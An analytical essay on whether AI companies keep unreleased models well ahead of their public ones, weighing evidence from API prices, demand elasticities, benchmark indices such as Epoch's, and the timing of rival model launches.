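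These internal models may have been far ahead only in mathematics, which few customers pay for, and that could explain why API prices didn't reveal them. But if prices can't reveal a model able to prove famous conjectures, they aren't much use for detecting hidden models.

In two of the three windows, the company with the withheld model charged the same as a major rival, and in the other it charged about twice as much. Similar prices therefore don't prove that there is no large gap between released and unreleased models. We can't calculate a proper likelihood ratio for similar prices from these windows, because we have no period in which we know that the companies had no better unreleased model.

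Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had matching headline prices in November, but their rates for stored text differ. An AI agent working on a long coding task rereads the earlier conversation at every step, and companies charge a lower rate for this stored text. Fable costs $0.20 per million stored tokens. OpenAI charges $0.40 for Astra, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026). A job with 10 million stored tokens, 200,000 new ones and 100,000 written by the model costs $7.60 with Fable and $9.60 with Astra, or 26% more.

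The same job shows how easy it is to overestimate the saving from a price cut. Woolf put stored text at 96% to 99% of a coding agent's token expenditure, and concluded that the 75% cut in the price of stored text on 1 September made the whole model 70% to 75% cheaper. This is right if those percentages are shares of spending, but the saving is smaller if they are shares of tokens. Stored text makes up 97% of the tokens in this job, yet the cut lowers the bill from $17.00 to $9.50, or 44%.

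### Equal prices and collusion

Equal prices can also be a sign that companies have agreed not to compete. In *A Variance Screen for Collusion* (2006), Rosa Abrantes-Metz and colleagues studied what the US military paid for frozen fish before and after a bid-rigging conspiracy collapsed. After the collapse, the average price fell by 16%, and the standard deviation, which measures how much prices vary, more than tripled. They suggested that investigators could screen for collusion by looking for unusually steady prices. When they tried this on petrol stations in Louisville, Kentucky, they found no suspicious groups of stations.

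Such a screen might well flag AI models, because closed models rarely changed price in 2025, and GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had identical list prices for 67 days in the autumn of 2026. It would also flag the companies that resell closed models. Demirer and colleagues found that resellers charge almost the same price for the same closed model, but this is probably because their contracts with the model's maker set the price.

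I don't think the pattern looks much like a cartel. Prices fell sharply in 2026, and Anthropic undercut OpenAI just when a cartel would have wanted it to keep its prices up. Companies that publish their prices can also match each other without an agreement. Still, steady and equal prices can come from contracts, imitation or collusion as well as from similar products, and none of these depends on the companies' unreleased models.

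### Inferring a model's size from its price

Some analysts use price and speed to estimate how large a public model is, which might help them judge whether it had a larger teacher. To write a token, chips have to read the model's parameters from memory, so larger models tend to be slower and cost more to run. Suppose the chips that serve one copy of a model can read 20 trillion bytes a second, and customers see it write 100 tokens a second. In the hundredth of a second that each token takes, the chips can read at most 200 billion bytes. If each parameter takes one byte, the model uses at most 200 billion parameters per token. The price provides a second check, since a company rarely sells for less than its running costs for long.

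Outsiders don't know how many chips serve each copy or how compactly the company stores the parameters. With twice as many chips and half a byte per parameter, a model with 800 billion parameters could run at the same speed. The company may also have a small model draft several tokens for the large one to check at once, which raises the speed without shrinking the large model. In December 2024 Ege Erdil of Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion, and warned that these figures could easily be off by a factor of two.

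A larger error comes from models that use only some of their parameters for each token. Du gives the example of a DeepSeek model with 671 billion parameters that uses 37 billion at a time. Its price and speed mostly reflect the smaller number, so an estimate of total size based on them would be too low by a factor of 18.

Companies can also change a price without changing the model. The price of GPT-5.6 Luna fell 80% overnight, with no matching drop in its number of parameters. Anthropic sells a fast mode of Fable 5.2 that runs up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price, so the speed would suggest a smaller model while the price would suggest a larger one. In November 2024, Anthropic charged four times as much for Claude 3.5 Haiku as for the previous Haiku and said this was because the new model was more intelligent, so by its own account the price followed *d* rather than cost.

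Training costs are also hard to infer from prices. In Du's sample of 18 models, a model that cost twice as much to train sold for about 35% more, and training cost explained only 22% of the variation in prices.

### The disputed teacher of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

In December 2024 SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic had trained a large model, Claude 3.5 Opus, and decided not to sell it. Anthropic reportedly used it instead to generate training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to judge Sonnet's answers. Sonnet became much better while costing about the same to run, and customers had little reason to pay for the larger model. If the report is correct, people who used Sonnet that autumn were unknowingly buying some of the unreleased model's ability.

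Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied it the next month in an essay about DeepSeek and US export controls, writing that no larger or more expensive model had played any part in training 3.5 Sonnet. Amodei knew the facts first-hand, and SemiAnalysis didn't name its sources. But he was also using Sonnet's training cost, a few tens of millions of dollars, to argue that DeepSeek's low costs were less remarkable than they seemed. That comparison would have been undermined if training Sonnet had also required an expensive unreleased model.

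The two accounts may not be about the same model. Anthropic released one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and an improved version, under the same name, in October. Amodei said Sonnet was trained nine to twelve months before he wrote, which fits the June version. The SemiAnalysis report makes more sense for the October one. Amodei's denial was also about how Anthropic had trained Sonnet, so it could be true even if a larger model existed. I lean towards believing him about the June version and am unsure about the October one.

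Prices can't settle the matter. Anthropic charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for Claude 3 Sonnet, and kept those prices for both the June and October versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

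## How interchangeable the models are

In *Up the Stack*, Narayanan and Kapur argue that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell models that behave much alike, that customers can easily switch between them, and that open-weight models are good enough for a growing share of work. Their argument is about profits, which they expect competition to reduce, not about unreleased models. To infer that no company has an unreleased model that is special, we would also need to know whether customers do treat rival models as substitutes, and whether the models they can buy resemble the ones they can't.

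### Measuring substitution

Economists measure substitution with elasticities. The own-price elasticity of a product is the percentage change in its sales divided by the percentage change in its price. The cross-price elasticity is the percentage change in another product's sales divided by that same price change.

Suppose company A raises its price by 10%, from $10 to $11 per million tokens. Its sales fall from 100 billion tokens to 92 billion, and sales of company B's model rise from 200 billion to 202 billion. A's own-price elasticity is −8%/10%, or −0.8. The cross-price elasticity of B's model is 1%/10%, or 0.1.

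If the two models were perfect substitutes, a 1% rise in A's price would send all of A's customers to B, and A's own-price elasticity would be at least 100 in size. So if AI models were a commodity, we should see very large elasticities.

### What the demand studies found

The estimates are far smaller than that. The elasticity of about −1 used in the earlier pricing example comes from Demirer and colleagues, who compared daily use across hosts of the same open-weight model and estimated −1.11. Differences in model ability can't explain such a weak response to price, because the hosts all offer the same weights.

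Differences in service might lead customers to prefer one host of a model over another. Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied hosts in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, using AI Ping, a Chinese service that routes requests among them. Most listed prices for popular models were within 5% of the official price, but the hosts differed in speed, in how much text they accepted and in how they reported errors. Some hosts responded slowly to fewer than 0.3% of requests, others to nearly 5%. A few returned error messages with a code that means success, so a customer's software could easily mistake them for answers. When AI Ping chose the host, DeepSeek-V3.2 generated text about 90% faster on average than through the official service. Several of the researchers work for AI Ping, which has an interest in showing that routing helps. Still, if customers don't treat two copies of one model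 as interchangeable, a low elasticity between two different models is poor evidence that one is more capable.

Substitution between rival models is hard to measure, mainly because their prices hardly ever change. Lisk (2026), in *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, a New York University thesis, followed 53 models for 27 weeks from August 2025. Only about 0.02% of the variation in price came from changes in individual models' prices. The rest was fixed differences between models, which can't show how customers respond to a price change. Lisk therefore combined the models into 20 products, such as all of one company's flagships. A product's average price moves more, but partly because customers shift between the models in it, so the average can fall without any company cutting a price.

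Lisk estimated an own-price elasticity of −0.78 for these products. Customers mostly switched between models of the same type, open or proprietary. The average cross-price elasticity was 0.126 within a type and 0.008 between types. If one proprietary product became 10% more expensive, use of another proprietary product would rise by about 1.3%, and use of an open one by less than 0.1%.

That contrast was more robust than the own-price elasticity. Lisk had to assume what share of AI use happens outside OpenRouter, and lowering that share from half of the market to a third moved the own-price estimate to −1.10. Lisk's model also allowed for only two groups, so it can't show whether flagships compete mainly with other flagships. That question would matter more to a company deciding whether to release a new flagship.

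Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, used a longer OpenRouter record and estimated an own-price elasticity of about −0.7. This is suspiciously small, because a company that raised its price by 10% and lost only 7% of its sales would earn 2.3% more revenue while serving fewer tokens, so it should keep raising the price. Lisk suggests that companies may charge too little on purpose, to win users who will later find it hard to leave. Alternatively, the estimates may be too small. Expensive models may have advantages that test scores miss, which would hide some of the response to price. Customers also take time to switch, and Zhang and colleagues found that half of the eventual adjustment takes about five and a half weeks.

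*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analyzed records of more than 100 trillion tokens and found almost no relationship between price and use. A model that was 10% cheaper had only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. But this compares different models and doesn't measure how customers respond when one model's price changes. If better models cost more, the effects of quality and price on use will roughly cancel out, and use will barely vary with price even if every customer is price-sensitive.

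The closest thing to an experiment is a promotion described in OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna were half price on OpenRouter from 27 July to 14 August 2026, and OpenAI's list-price cuts on 30 July brought the total discounts to 60% for Terra and 90% for Luna. Daily use of Terra rose to 5.6 times its earlier level, and use of Luna to 13.8 times. Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had no discount, rose by only 11%. About three quarters of the share that Terra and Luna gained came from other companies' models.

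This looks like much freer switching than the studies found, but all three models had launched only on 9 July, and Terra and Luna might have grown quickly anyway. Their prices doubled when the promotion ended, yet average daily use over the next six days was 38% higher than during the promotion. Only about 32% of the customers who had used them during the promotion were still using them, so a minority of large customers must have accounted for most of the later use.

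On 10 August, while customers were moving to OpenAI's discounted models, Anthropic announced the first mathematical result from its unreleased research version of Claude. Customers could therefore switch easily between the models on sale even though Anthropic had a better one it had not released.

### How OpenRouter's customers differ

All of these studies of rival models use data from OpenRouter, whose customers chose a marketplace that makes switching easy. Programming accounts for about half of the tokens that OpenRouter classifies. The data doesn't cover large companies with negotiated contracts or the AI companies' own consumer products. Zhang and colleagues expect large companies to change models more slowly, because they have to test a new one before relying on it. Consumer products may change faster, since the company can replace the default model for everyone at once.

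Demirer and colleagues found in the Azure records that the share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to nearly 50% in mid-2025. But most firms using several models still sent over 90% of their work to one of them, which looks more like trying out alternatives than regularly switching. The closed models Azure sold were mainly OpenAI's, so these firms also had fewer competing models to choose from.

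Customers who buy a finished product have more to lose by leaving. Narayanan and Kapur point out that a product accumulates a customer's documents, history and workflows, even if its underlying model is easy to replace. Some users also get attached to a model's personality, and OpenAI brought back GPT-4o after such users protested. OpenRouter's figures therefore probably overstate how readily the average business switches.

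### A common interface, easy work and hard work

People who call models interchangeable may mean that the models accept requests in the same format, do equally well on easy work, or do equally well on the hardest work.

Because OpenRouter uses a common format, a developer can switch models there by editing one short piece of text in a program. Li and colleagues tested 18 hosts and found that, for a given model, an average of 12.2 supported OpenAI's format and 3.6 supported Anthropic's. A shared format makes two models easier to swap, but it doesn't indicate what either can do.

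Much of the switching probably happens because models perform similarly on easy tasks. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces up to 80% lower prices for OpenAI GPT‑5.6 models* (2026) recommends Luna, the model whose use grew most during the promotion, for jobs such as classification and customer-service automation. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* reports that developers increasingly give easier tasks to cheap open models, and that automatic model selection has become standard in developer tools.

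Even in 2025, most purchased work didn't need the best model on sale. On the scale that Demirer and colleagues used, the best model in December 2025 scored above 0.7, but 90% of tokens came from models scoring about 0.6 or less. The average score, weighted by use, was 0.51 for programming and 0.32 for translation.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much ability matters for each kind of work, using the standard deviation, a measure of how widely models on sale differ. In programming, a model one standard deviation better had about 21 times the share of an otherwise similar model at the same price. In trivia, it had only 1.7 times the share, and the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no advantage. Models can therefore be close substitutes for one another in trivia but poor substitutes in programming.

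A made-up example shows how easy work can hide a large difference at the top. Suppose customers' jobs fall into three levels of difficulty, and two public models and one withheld model succeed at these rates:

| Difficulty | Share of purchased work | Public model A | Public model B | Withheld model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 80% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Hard | 18% | 80% | 70% | 95% |
| Hardest | 2% | 5% | 5% | 60% |
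| All purchased work | 100% | 93.7% | 91.9% | 97.5% |

The overall success rates of the two public models, A and B, differ by less than 2 percentage points, so customers could reasonably call them interchangeable. The withheld model is 12 times as likely to succeed on the hardest jobs, but its overall success rate is only 3.8 points higher than A's, so even customers who could try it would see a small overall difference. Raising its success rate on the hardest jobs to 90% wouldn't change how customers switch between A and B.

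The 2% is also misleading because it depends on what the public models can do. Few customers keep paying for jobs that fail 95% of the time, so usage data shows little of the demand for a much better model until someone sells one. Aubakirova and colleagues found some evidence of such demand after better models came out. Most users soon abandoned the models they tried, but about 40% of those who started using Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June were still using them five months later. The researchers think these users had jobs that no earlier model could do, but they didn't read anyone's prompts, so this explanation is a guess.

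Interchangeability also seems to have increased while companies had stronger models in-house. According to Zhang and colleagues, a one-unit advantage multiplied a model's share by about 24 before May 2025 and by about 13 afterwards. They link the drop to customers concentrating on a few leading models of similar ability. All three known windows came after May 2025, but the estimates end in May 2026 and so cover only the first two, when OpenAI and then Anthropic had better models than the public ones. The likelihood ratio of easy substitution is therefore probably close to 1. It might be slightly lower, because a company that distilled a much stronger model into its products could make them harder to replace.

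### The revenue a company gives up by withholding

Demand for the best coding models is a reason to doubt that companies withhold much for long. In early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a favorite of programmers, took more than 80% of spending on OpenRouter, although hundreds of cheaper models were available. Aubakirova and colleagues found that customers used its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about 1.5 times as much as Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, although they paid about 13 times as much per token for it. Tunguz noted in *There's not enough AI* that the output price of Google's flagship rose from $1.50 to $12 over four generations. If customers pay this much for extra ability, a company that withholds a better model gives up a lot of money.

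In the data from Zhang and colleagues, the average ability of the models customers used rose by about one unit a year, so a six-month lead is roughly half a unit. By their main estimate, that lead would multiply the ratio of a model's share to its competitors' share by about 3.9. A model with 10% of the market would have about 30% if it were six months better at the same price.

Waiting to release a model is also expensive, because rivals catch up. Zhang and colleagues found that a leading model's share of revenue halves in about 12 weeks. If rivals keep to their schedules and the market doesn't grow, a company that holds back a finished model for 42 days loses about 29% of the model's lifetime revenue. Ordinary customers waited 105 days for a model that matched Mythos Preview, and a delay that long would lose the company about 58%.

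These figures are probably too high, because a new model also takes sales from the company's own products. Demirer and colleagues found that when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, with little effect on other companies' models. The release may have brought in little extra money at first, though without it Anthropic might later have lost those customers to a rival. The estimates also come from customers who switch unusually easily, and a company without spare chips couldn't serve three times as many customers.

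Even a company that cares only about revenue will hold some improvements back for a while. In the model that Zhang and colleagues use, each release has a fixed cost for evaluation, safety work and setup, so a company waits until its improvement is large enough to attract many customers. If safety testing becomes more expensive, the company waits for a larger improvement, and the gap between its internal and public models grows.

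A company with a finished model, enough chips and no special reason to wait is less likely to hold the model back for long, because it would lose revenue. Anthropic had such a reason with Mythos Preview. This argument can help outsiders judge how common large gaps between released and unreleased models are likely to be, but not which companies have them, because every company selling to the same customers faces much the same loss.

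## Similar scores and same-day releases

A company that loses revenue by waiting should hurry to release its best model once a rival overtakes it. So when the leading companies launch models with similar scores within days of each other, they may be about level and have little in reserve, depending on why the scores and dates are so close.

### How the two main indices work

Most comparisons of leading models rely on the Epoch Capabilities Index or the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Epoch AI builds its index from 41 benchmarks with item response theory, a method that examiners also use to compare people who took different tests. Each benchmark has a difficulty, *D*, which is the ability a model needs to score 50%, and a slope, *a*, which measures how sharply scores rise around that point. For a model of ability *C*:

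expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

On a made-up benchmark with a difficulty of 160 and a slope of 0.2, a model with an ability of 150 scores 12%, one at 160 scores 50%, and one at 165 scores 73%. Epoch fits all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best reproduce the observed scores. It can therefore compare two models that were tested on mostly different benchmarks.

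The Artificial Analysis index averages the results of nine tests with fixed weights. In version 5, launched on 27 October (Artificial Analysis, 2026), office work, coding, science and general knowledge each count for a quarter. One coding test, which checks whether a software project's maintainer would accept a model's changes, has a weight of 15%, so a 10-point gain on it raises a model's index score by 1.5 points.

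scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, objected that fixed weights ignore how hard each test is and how well it separates strong models. The blogger thought the Artificial Analysis index measured everyday usefulness rather than general ability. That criticism was of an earlier version, in which agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of the weight.

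In November 2026, Anthropic led on both indices. Epoch AI scored Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, against 169 for the previous leader, GPT-6 Astra. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had scored 166 in October. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second to Fable 5.2, with a score of about 62, five points above GPT-6 Astra. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60.

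How close two models look depends on the index. In September, Epoch placed GPT-6 Astra two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) placed Astra five points behind Fable and no better than OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol.

Models with similar overall scores can also have different strengths. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee scored GPT-6 Astra at 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167 for software engineering. In June, ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 led GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 to 160 on Epoch's index. But according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Fable 5 scored 88% and the standard GPT-5.5 about 75% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems.

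Even a small difference in total score can reflect a real difference in capability. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) introduced a way to compare two models directly. With this method, Epoch AI found a 99% probability that GPT-6 Astra was more capable than Fable 5.1, although their October scores were only 3 points apart. It found a 72% probability that Astra was more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, which had the same rounded score as Astra.

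### Why scores bunch near the top of a test

In Epoch's formula, *a*(*C* − *D*) is the model's logit on that benchmark, the natural logarithm of its odds of success. The effect of a one-logit rise in ability on the score depends on the model's starting score.

| Score before | Score after gaining one logit | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 23 |
| 80% | 92% | 12 |
| 95% | 98% | 3 |
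| 99% | 99.6% | 0.6 |

Suppose two models differ by one logit and take a test of 100 questions. If they score about 50% and 73%, the difference is 3.5 times the standard error (the typical size of a chance difference), which is too large to mistake for luck. If they score 95% and 98%, the difference is only 1.2 times the standard error, and most people would call the models equal. A few questions with wrong answer keys would hide even that difference.

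OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model scored at or near the maximum on several well-known tests, with 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 99.9% on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's internal models, however strong, could have beaten Astra by at most 2 percentage points on that tier of FrontierMath and 0.1 on ARC-AGI-3.

Testers respond by replacing easy tests with harder ones. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, because the best models had mastered it. But a test made only of very hard questions cannot separate weaker models. *A benchmark is a sensor* points out that mixing difficulties lets a test cover a wider range of ability but makes its results noisier. A test with 1,000 questions at one level is precise within a narrow band of ability, while spreading the same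 number over many levels leaves few questions at each.

Models can also get similar scores because they all do poorly. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for employees. Pass/fail results alone would make the six look equally good, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led Epoch's index.

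### How far open models lag

The gap between open-weight and closed models is the best-measured in the industry, but estimates still range from Epoch's four months in early 2026 to the eight to ten months found on private tests.

Tuning to public tests explains part of the difference. When Artificial Analysis launched version 5 of its index, 60% of which uses private questions or withheld answers, the lead of closed models over open ones widened from 3 points to 12. The new version also changed the subjects tested, so tuning does not explain all of this increase.

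The methods differ too. The estimate from private tests measures the time between a closed model first reaching a given score and an open model reaching it. Epoch uses a lenient test for when an open model has caught up, which produces a shorter lag. Private testing may also make open models look worse than they are, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open models through outside hosts, and some hosts serve slightly faulty versions.

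How far behind a model appears depends heavily on the choice of index. scaling01 put Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026, about a month and a half behind American models on the Artificial Analysis index and about five months behind on Epoch AI's. For cybersecurity alone, Epoch AI estimated in October that the best open model was six to seven months behind.

All these lags compare open models with released closed models, so they depend on when companies release their work. If a company finishes a model in January and launches it in May, and an open model matches it in September, the measured lag is four months, even though the open developer was eight months behind.

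A shrinking open-closed gap could therefore mean that companies are withholding models. scaling01 argued that Kimi K3 looked close to the frontier because Anthropic and OpenAI were holding back Fable 5.1 and GPT-6, which had presumably finished training. At the time, scaling01 put Fable 5 at 160 on Epoch's index and Kimi K3 at about 155.5. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 166, which more than doubled the gap. This fits the argument, but it doesn't show that Astra was already that good in July, seven weeks before its release.

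SemiAnalysis accepted that safety testing at American companies might shorten the measured lag, but didn't think this explained the trend, because GPT-4 had also been held for a long time before release. On SemiAnalysis's own set of tests, open models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview and 4.8 months to pass Anthropic's Opus 4.5.

### Other reasons for similar scores

Companies draw on the same research. According to SemiAnalysis, every major AI company was publishing work by mid-2024 on models that spend more computation on each answer. OpenAI released o1-preview that September, and DeepSeek released its open reasoning model R1 in January 2025. R1 trailed o1-preview by 12 points on SemiAnalysis's composite score, whereas the first serious open rival to GPT-3.5 had trailed it by 36. DeepSeek could close most of the gap quickly because the general approach was already public.

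Distillation also makes scores more similar, but only by moving them towards those of models that outsiders can use, so public models can become more alike without getting any closer to a withheld one. According to scaling01, Anthropic has several times traced attempts to distil its models to Chinese companies, though nobody outside knows how much this helped them.

Developers may also train for the same benchmarks. SemiAnalysis notes that they can raise a model's score on a public benchmark by training it on tasks that closely resemble the benchmark. If three companies do this for the same twenty benchmarks, their models will score alike on those but may differ a lot on other work.

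Launch announcements make models look even closer, because companies choose which results to publish. Moonshot reported 35 benchmarks for Kimi K3, which beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them. But scaling01 noticed that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent skills, and none tested long documents or serious mathematics. When Epoch ran FrontierMath, Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

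Companies can also choose the testing setup. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup of ARC Prize, which runs the test, according to EconoTimes (2026). The 99.9% score in OpenAI's announcement came from a different setup, with a "Provider Adapter". Epoch reduces this problem by running many tests itself and using independent leaderboards, which publish results whether or not they are favorable to the company.

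Frequent releases also make leads small. Between 11 December 2025 and 23 April 2026, four models in turn raised the record on Epoch AI's index from 154.2 to 159.4, by an average of 1.3 points each. Steady progress at 14 points a year would have added 5.1 points in those 133 days, or 1.3 points for each new record, so it could explain the small leads even if companies weren't releasing just enough to beat each other.

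Finally, if all the companies delay their releases by the same amount, the delay doesn't change the spread of public scores. Suppose three companies have internal models that score 172, 170 and 168, and each releases its models four months after finishing them. If scores rise 14 points a year, their public models score about 167, 165 and 163. The spread is 4 points for both sets of models, and it would still be 4 if the companies all waited a year. Similar public scores may show that the companies are level with each other, but they don't limit how far their internal models could be ahead of their public ones.

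### Public scores in the known windows

The table compares the three leading companies' best public models on Epoch's index at times when at least one of the companies had a stronger model it had not released. It leaves out OpenAI's "Pro" versions, which cost much more to run.

| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Spread | Company with a stronger withheld model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 144.7 | 150.0 | 146.7 | 5.3 | OpenAI |
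| March 2026 | 155.3 | 156.1 | 156.6 | 1.3 | Anthropic |
| 23 October 2026 | 169 | 169 | 166 | 3 | Anthropic and OpenAI |

In March 2026 the three companies' scores were unusually close. Anthropic's was the lowest, but it probably had the best model, because its staff were already using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. scaling01 converted results from Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index and estimated that Mythos Preview would score 161 on Epoch's index, with a 90% range of 158 to 166. That is 5.7 points above Opus 4.6, or about five months of progress at the usual rate.

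The spread also changes quickly while companies are withholding models. On 23 October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had the same score. On 9 November, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and took a 5-point lead. Both companies had stronger unreleased models on both dates.

The spread was 3.8 points in late December 2025, when no company is known to have been withholding a stronger model. This comparison is imperfect, because companies routinely test models before release, so at least one probably had a better model then too. Still, 3.8 is in the middle of the values in the table, so the likelihood ratio of clustered scores is probably close to 1.

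Clustering isn't inevitable either. After GPT-4's year at the top of Epoch's index, the next-longest lead was o1's, at a little over three months. For nearly all of that time, OpenAI also had o3, whose test scores it published three days after releasing o1. OpenAI did stand out while it held a stronger model in reserve, but its lead on the index came from o1, which it was already selling.

### What a quick reply reveals

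Release dates might be more informative than scores, because a company that has just lost the lead has a strong reason to release the best model it has. If it responds with only a small improvement, the argument goes, it had no better model in reserve.

The table lists six launches that people could see as replies. The changes are in points on Epoch's index, except in the last row, and again exclude the Pro versions.

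| Rival's launch | Reply | Days later | Change from the company's previous best | Signs of earlier planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, 20 January 2025 | OpenAI o3-mini | 11 | −1.0 | OpenAI had announced it in December |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 31 March 2025 | OpenAI o3 | 16 | +4.4 | OpenAI had published test scores in December |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 23 | +3.7 | OpenAI said it had worked on the model for months |
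| Claude Mythos Preview, 7 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 16 | +2.1 | Epoch tested a pre-release version |
| Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, 22 September 2026 | Each other | 0 | +3 for Opus 5.5; none for GPT-6 Sol | Outside groups had already evaluated Opus 5.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, 9 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 8 | +5 on the Artificial Analysis index | None found |

R1 alarmed investors and briefly made DeepSeek's chatbot the most popular app. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman lays out plans for OpenAI’s much-anticipated GPT-5*, reported that Altman planned to "pull up some releases" in response. OpenAI released o3-mini within 11 days, but it had said in December that it would launch the model around the end of January. The model also scored slightly below o1, which was already on sale. OpenAI had a stronger model, o3, which it released 86 days after R1. An outsider who assumed o3-mini was OpenAI's best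 unreleased model would have wrongly concluded that the company had nothing better than o1.

The release of o3 is the best example in favour of the argument, because OpenAI had a stronger model in reserve and released it soon after losing the lead. In February, Nolan reported that Altman planned to combine OpenAI's reasoning models, including o3, with its other models in GPT-5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then took the top place on Epoch's index at the end of March. OpenAI launched o3 as a separate model 16 days later, and it scored 2.4 points higher than Google's.

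GPT-5.2 came 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro and beat it by only 0.3 points, which could look like a hurried effort to draw level. The timing makes it possible to estimate how much of the work OpenAI had already done. If a company improves by *r* points a year, then:

head start ≈ improvement − *r* × days to reply / 365

At 14 points a year, OpenAI would normally gain 0.9 points in 23 days. GPT-5.2 gained 3.7, so OpenAI had probably already done the work for about 2.8 of those points, or ten weeks of progress, when Google launched its model. OpenAI had released GPT-5.1 only five days before that launch, so it was evidently working on one model while it finished another. The work already done could include a half-trained model, so GPT-5.2 was not necessarily finished by then.

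The same calculation gives GPT-5.5 a head start of 1.5 points when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 may also have been Spud, the model that Redwood Research mentioned just before the announcement. OpenAI had less reason to hurry, since most customers couldn't buy Mythos Preview and so couldn't leave OpenAI for it. Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April, one day after the announcement. Meta couldn't have trained and tested a model in a day, so the timing was either a coincidence or a choice about when to launch a finished model.

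Releases have become more likely to fall close together by chance as companies release models more often. SemiAnalysis found that OpenAI and Anthropic have recently released a model every 51 days on average, down from every 120 days in the previous period and every 213 days in the one before that. A company that ignored its rivals and released a model every 51 days would have a 45% chance of releasing one in the 23 days after any given date. At one release every 213 days, the chance would be 11%.

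### The releases of 22 September 2026

On 22 September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 within hours of OpenAI launching GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Neither company could have built its release in response to the other's. According to Nolan, outside groups had already evaluated Opus 5.5, and Anthropic planned to release two smaller models from the same family in the following weeks. Sol and Luna were cheaper versions of GPT-6 Astra, which had come out 19 days earlier, and OpenAI often releases such versions after a flagship.

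Fortune didn't consider any of the launches a major advance in ability, although Opus 5.5 scored 3 points higher than Fable 5.1 on Epoch's index, matching Astra. The launches also came soon after the heads of both companies called on the industry to slow development of the most advanced models. The launches therefore reveal little about what either company would release if it were trying to show the best it could do.

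The companies may still have chosen the day with each other in mind. Epoch AI's release dates include two earlier days when both released a model. On 5 August 2025, Anthropic released Opus 4.1 and OpenAI released an open-weight model. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex.

Between the first of those dates and 23 April 2026, Anthropic launched its main models on seven days and OpenAI on eight. If both had picked at random from the 188 weekdays in that period, the expected number of shared dates would be 7 × 8/188, or 0.3, and the chance of two or more would be about 4%. OpenAI launched on a Thursday six times out of eight, and allowing for the days of the week each company used raises the chance to about 7%. Starting the count on a shared date also makes the pattern look stronger than it is. Even so, some of the timing was probably deliberate.

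A company can choose its launch day only if it has a model ready. Launches on the same day, or a few days apart, are therefore good evidence that companies hold finished models for a while before releasing them. These launches also set a lower limit on what each company had in reserve, since it had at least the model it launched.

### Why a reply doesn't set an upper limit

Anthropic's behaviour in the spring of 2026 contradicts the idea that a company will release its best work when it falls behind. Its best public model was already slightly behind its rivals' when OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March. Six weeks later, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which scored 156.2, 0.9 points above Opus 4.6 and still below Gemini 3.1 Pro. Mythos Preview was available only to selected partners, so an estimate of Anthropic's best model based on Opus 4.7 would have been about 5 points too low.

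OpenAI did something similar in November. After Fable 5.2 took the lead, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presented GPT-6.2 Astra as OpenAI's new frontier model. GPT-6.2 Astra came second to Fable 5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index and was no better than GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's separate coding index. At the time, OpenAI still had the stronger internal model that had produced its mathematical results.

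A slow reply is even harder to interpret, because the company may have nothing to release or may have a finished model in safety testing. scaling01 guessed that more thorough testing could add a month to American companies' releases compared with Chinese ones. The delay is likely to be longest for models with a big jump in ability, which matter most here, because testers have more to check.

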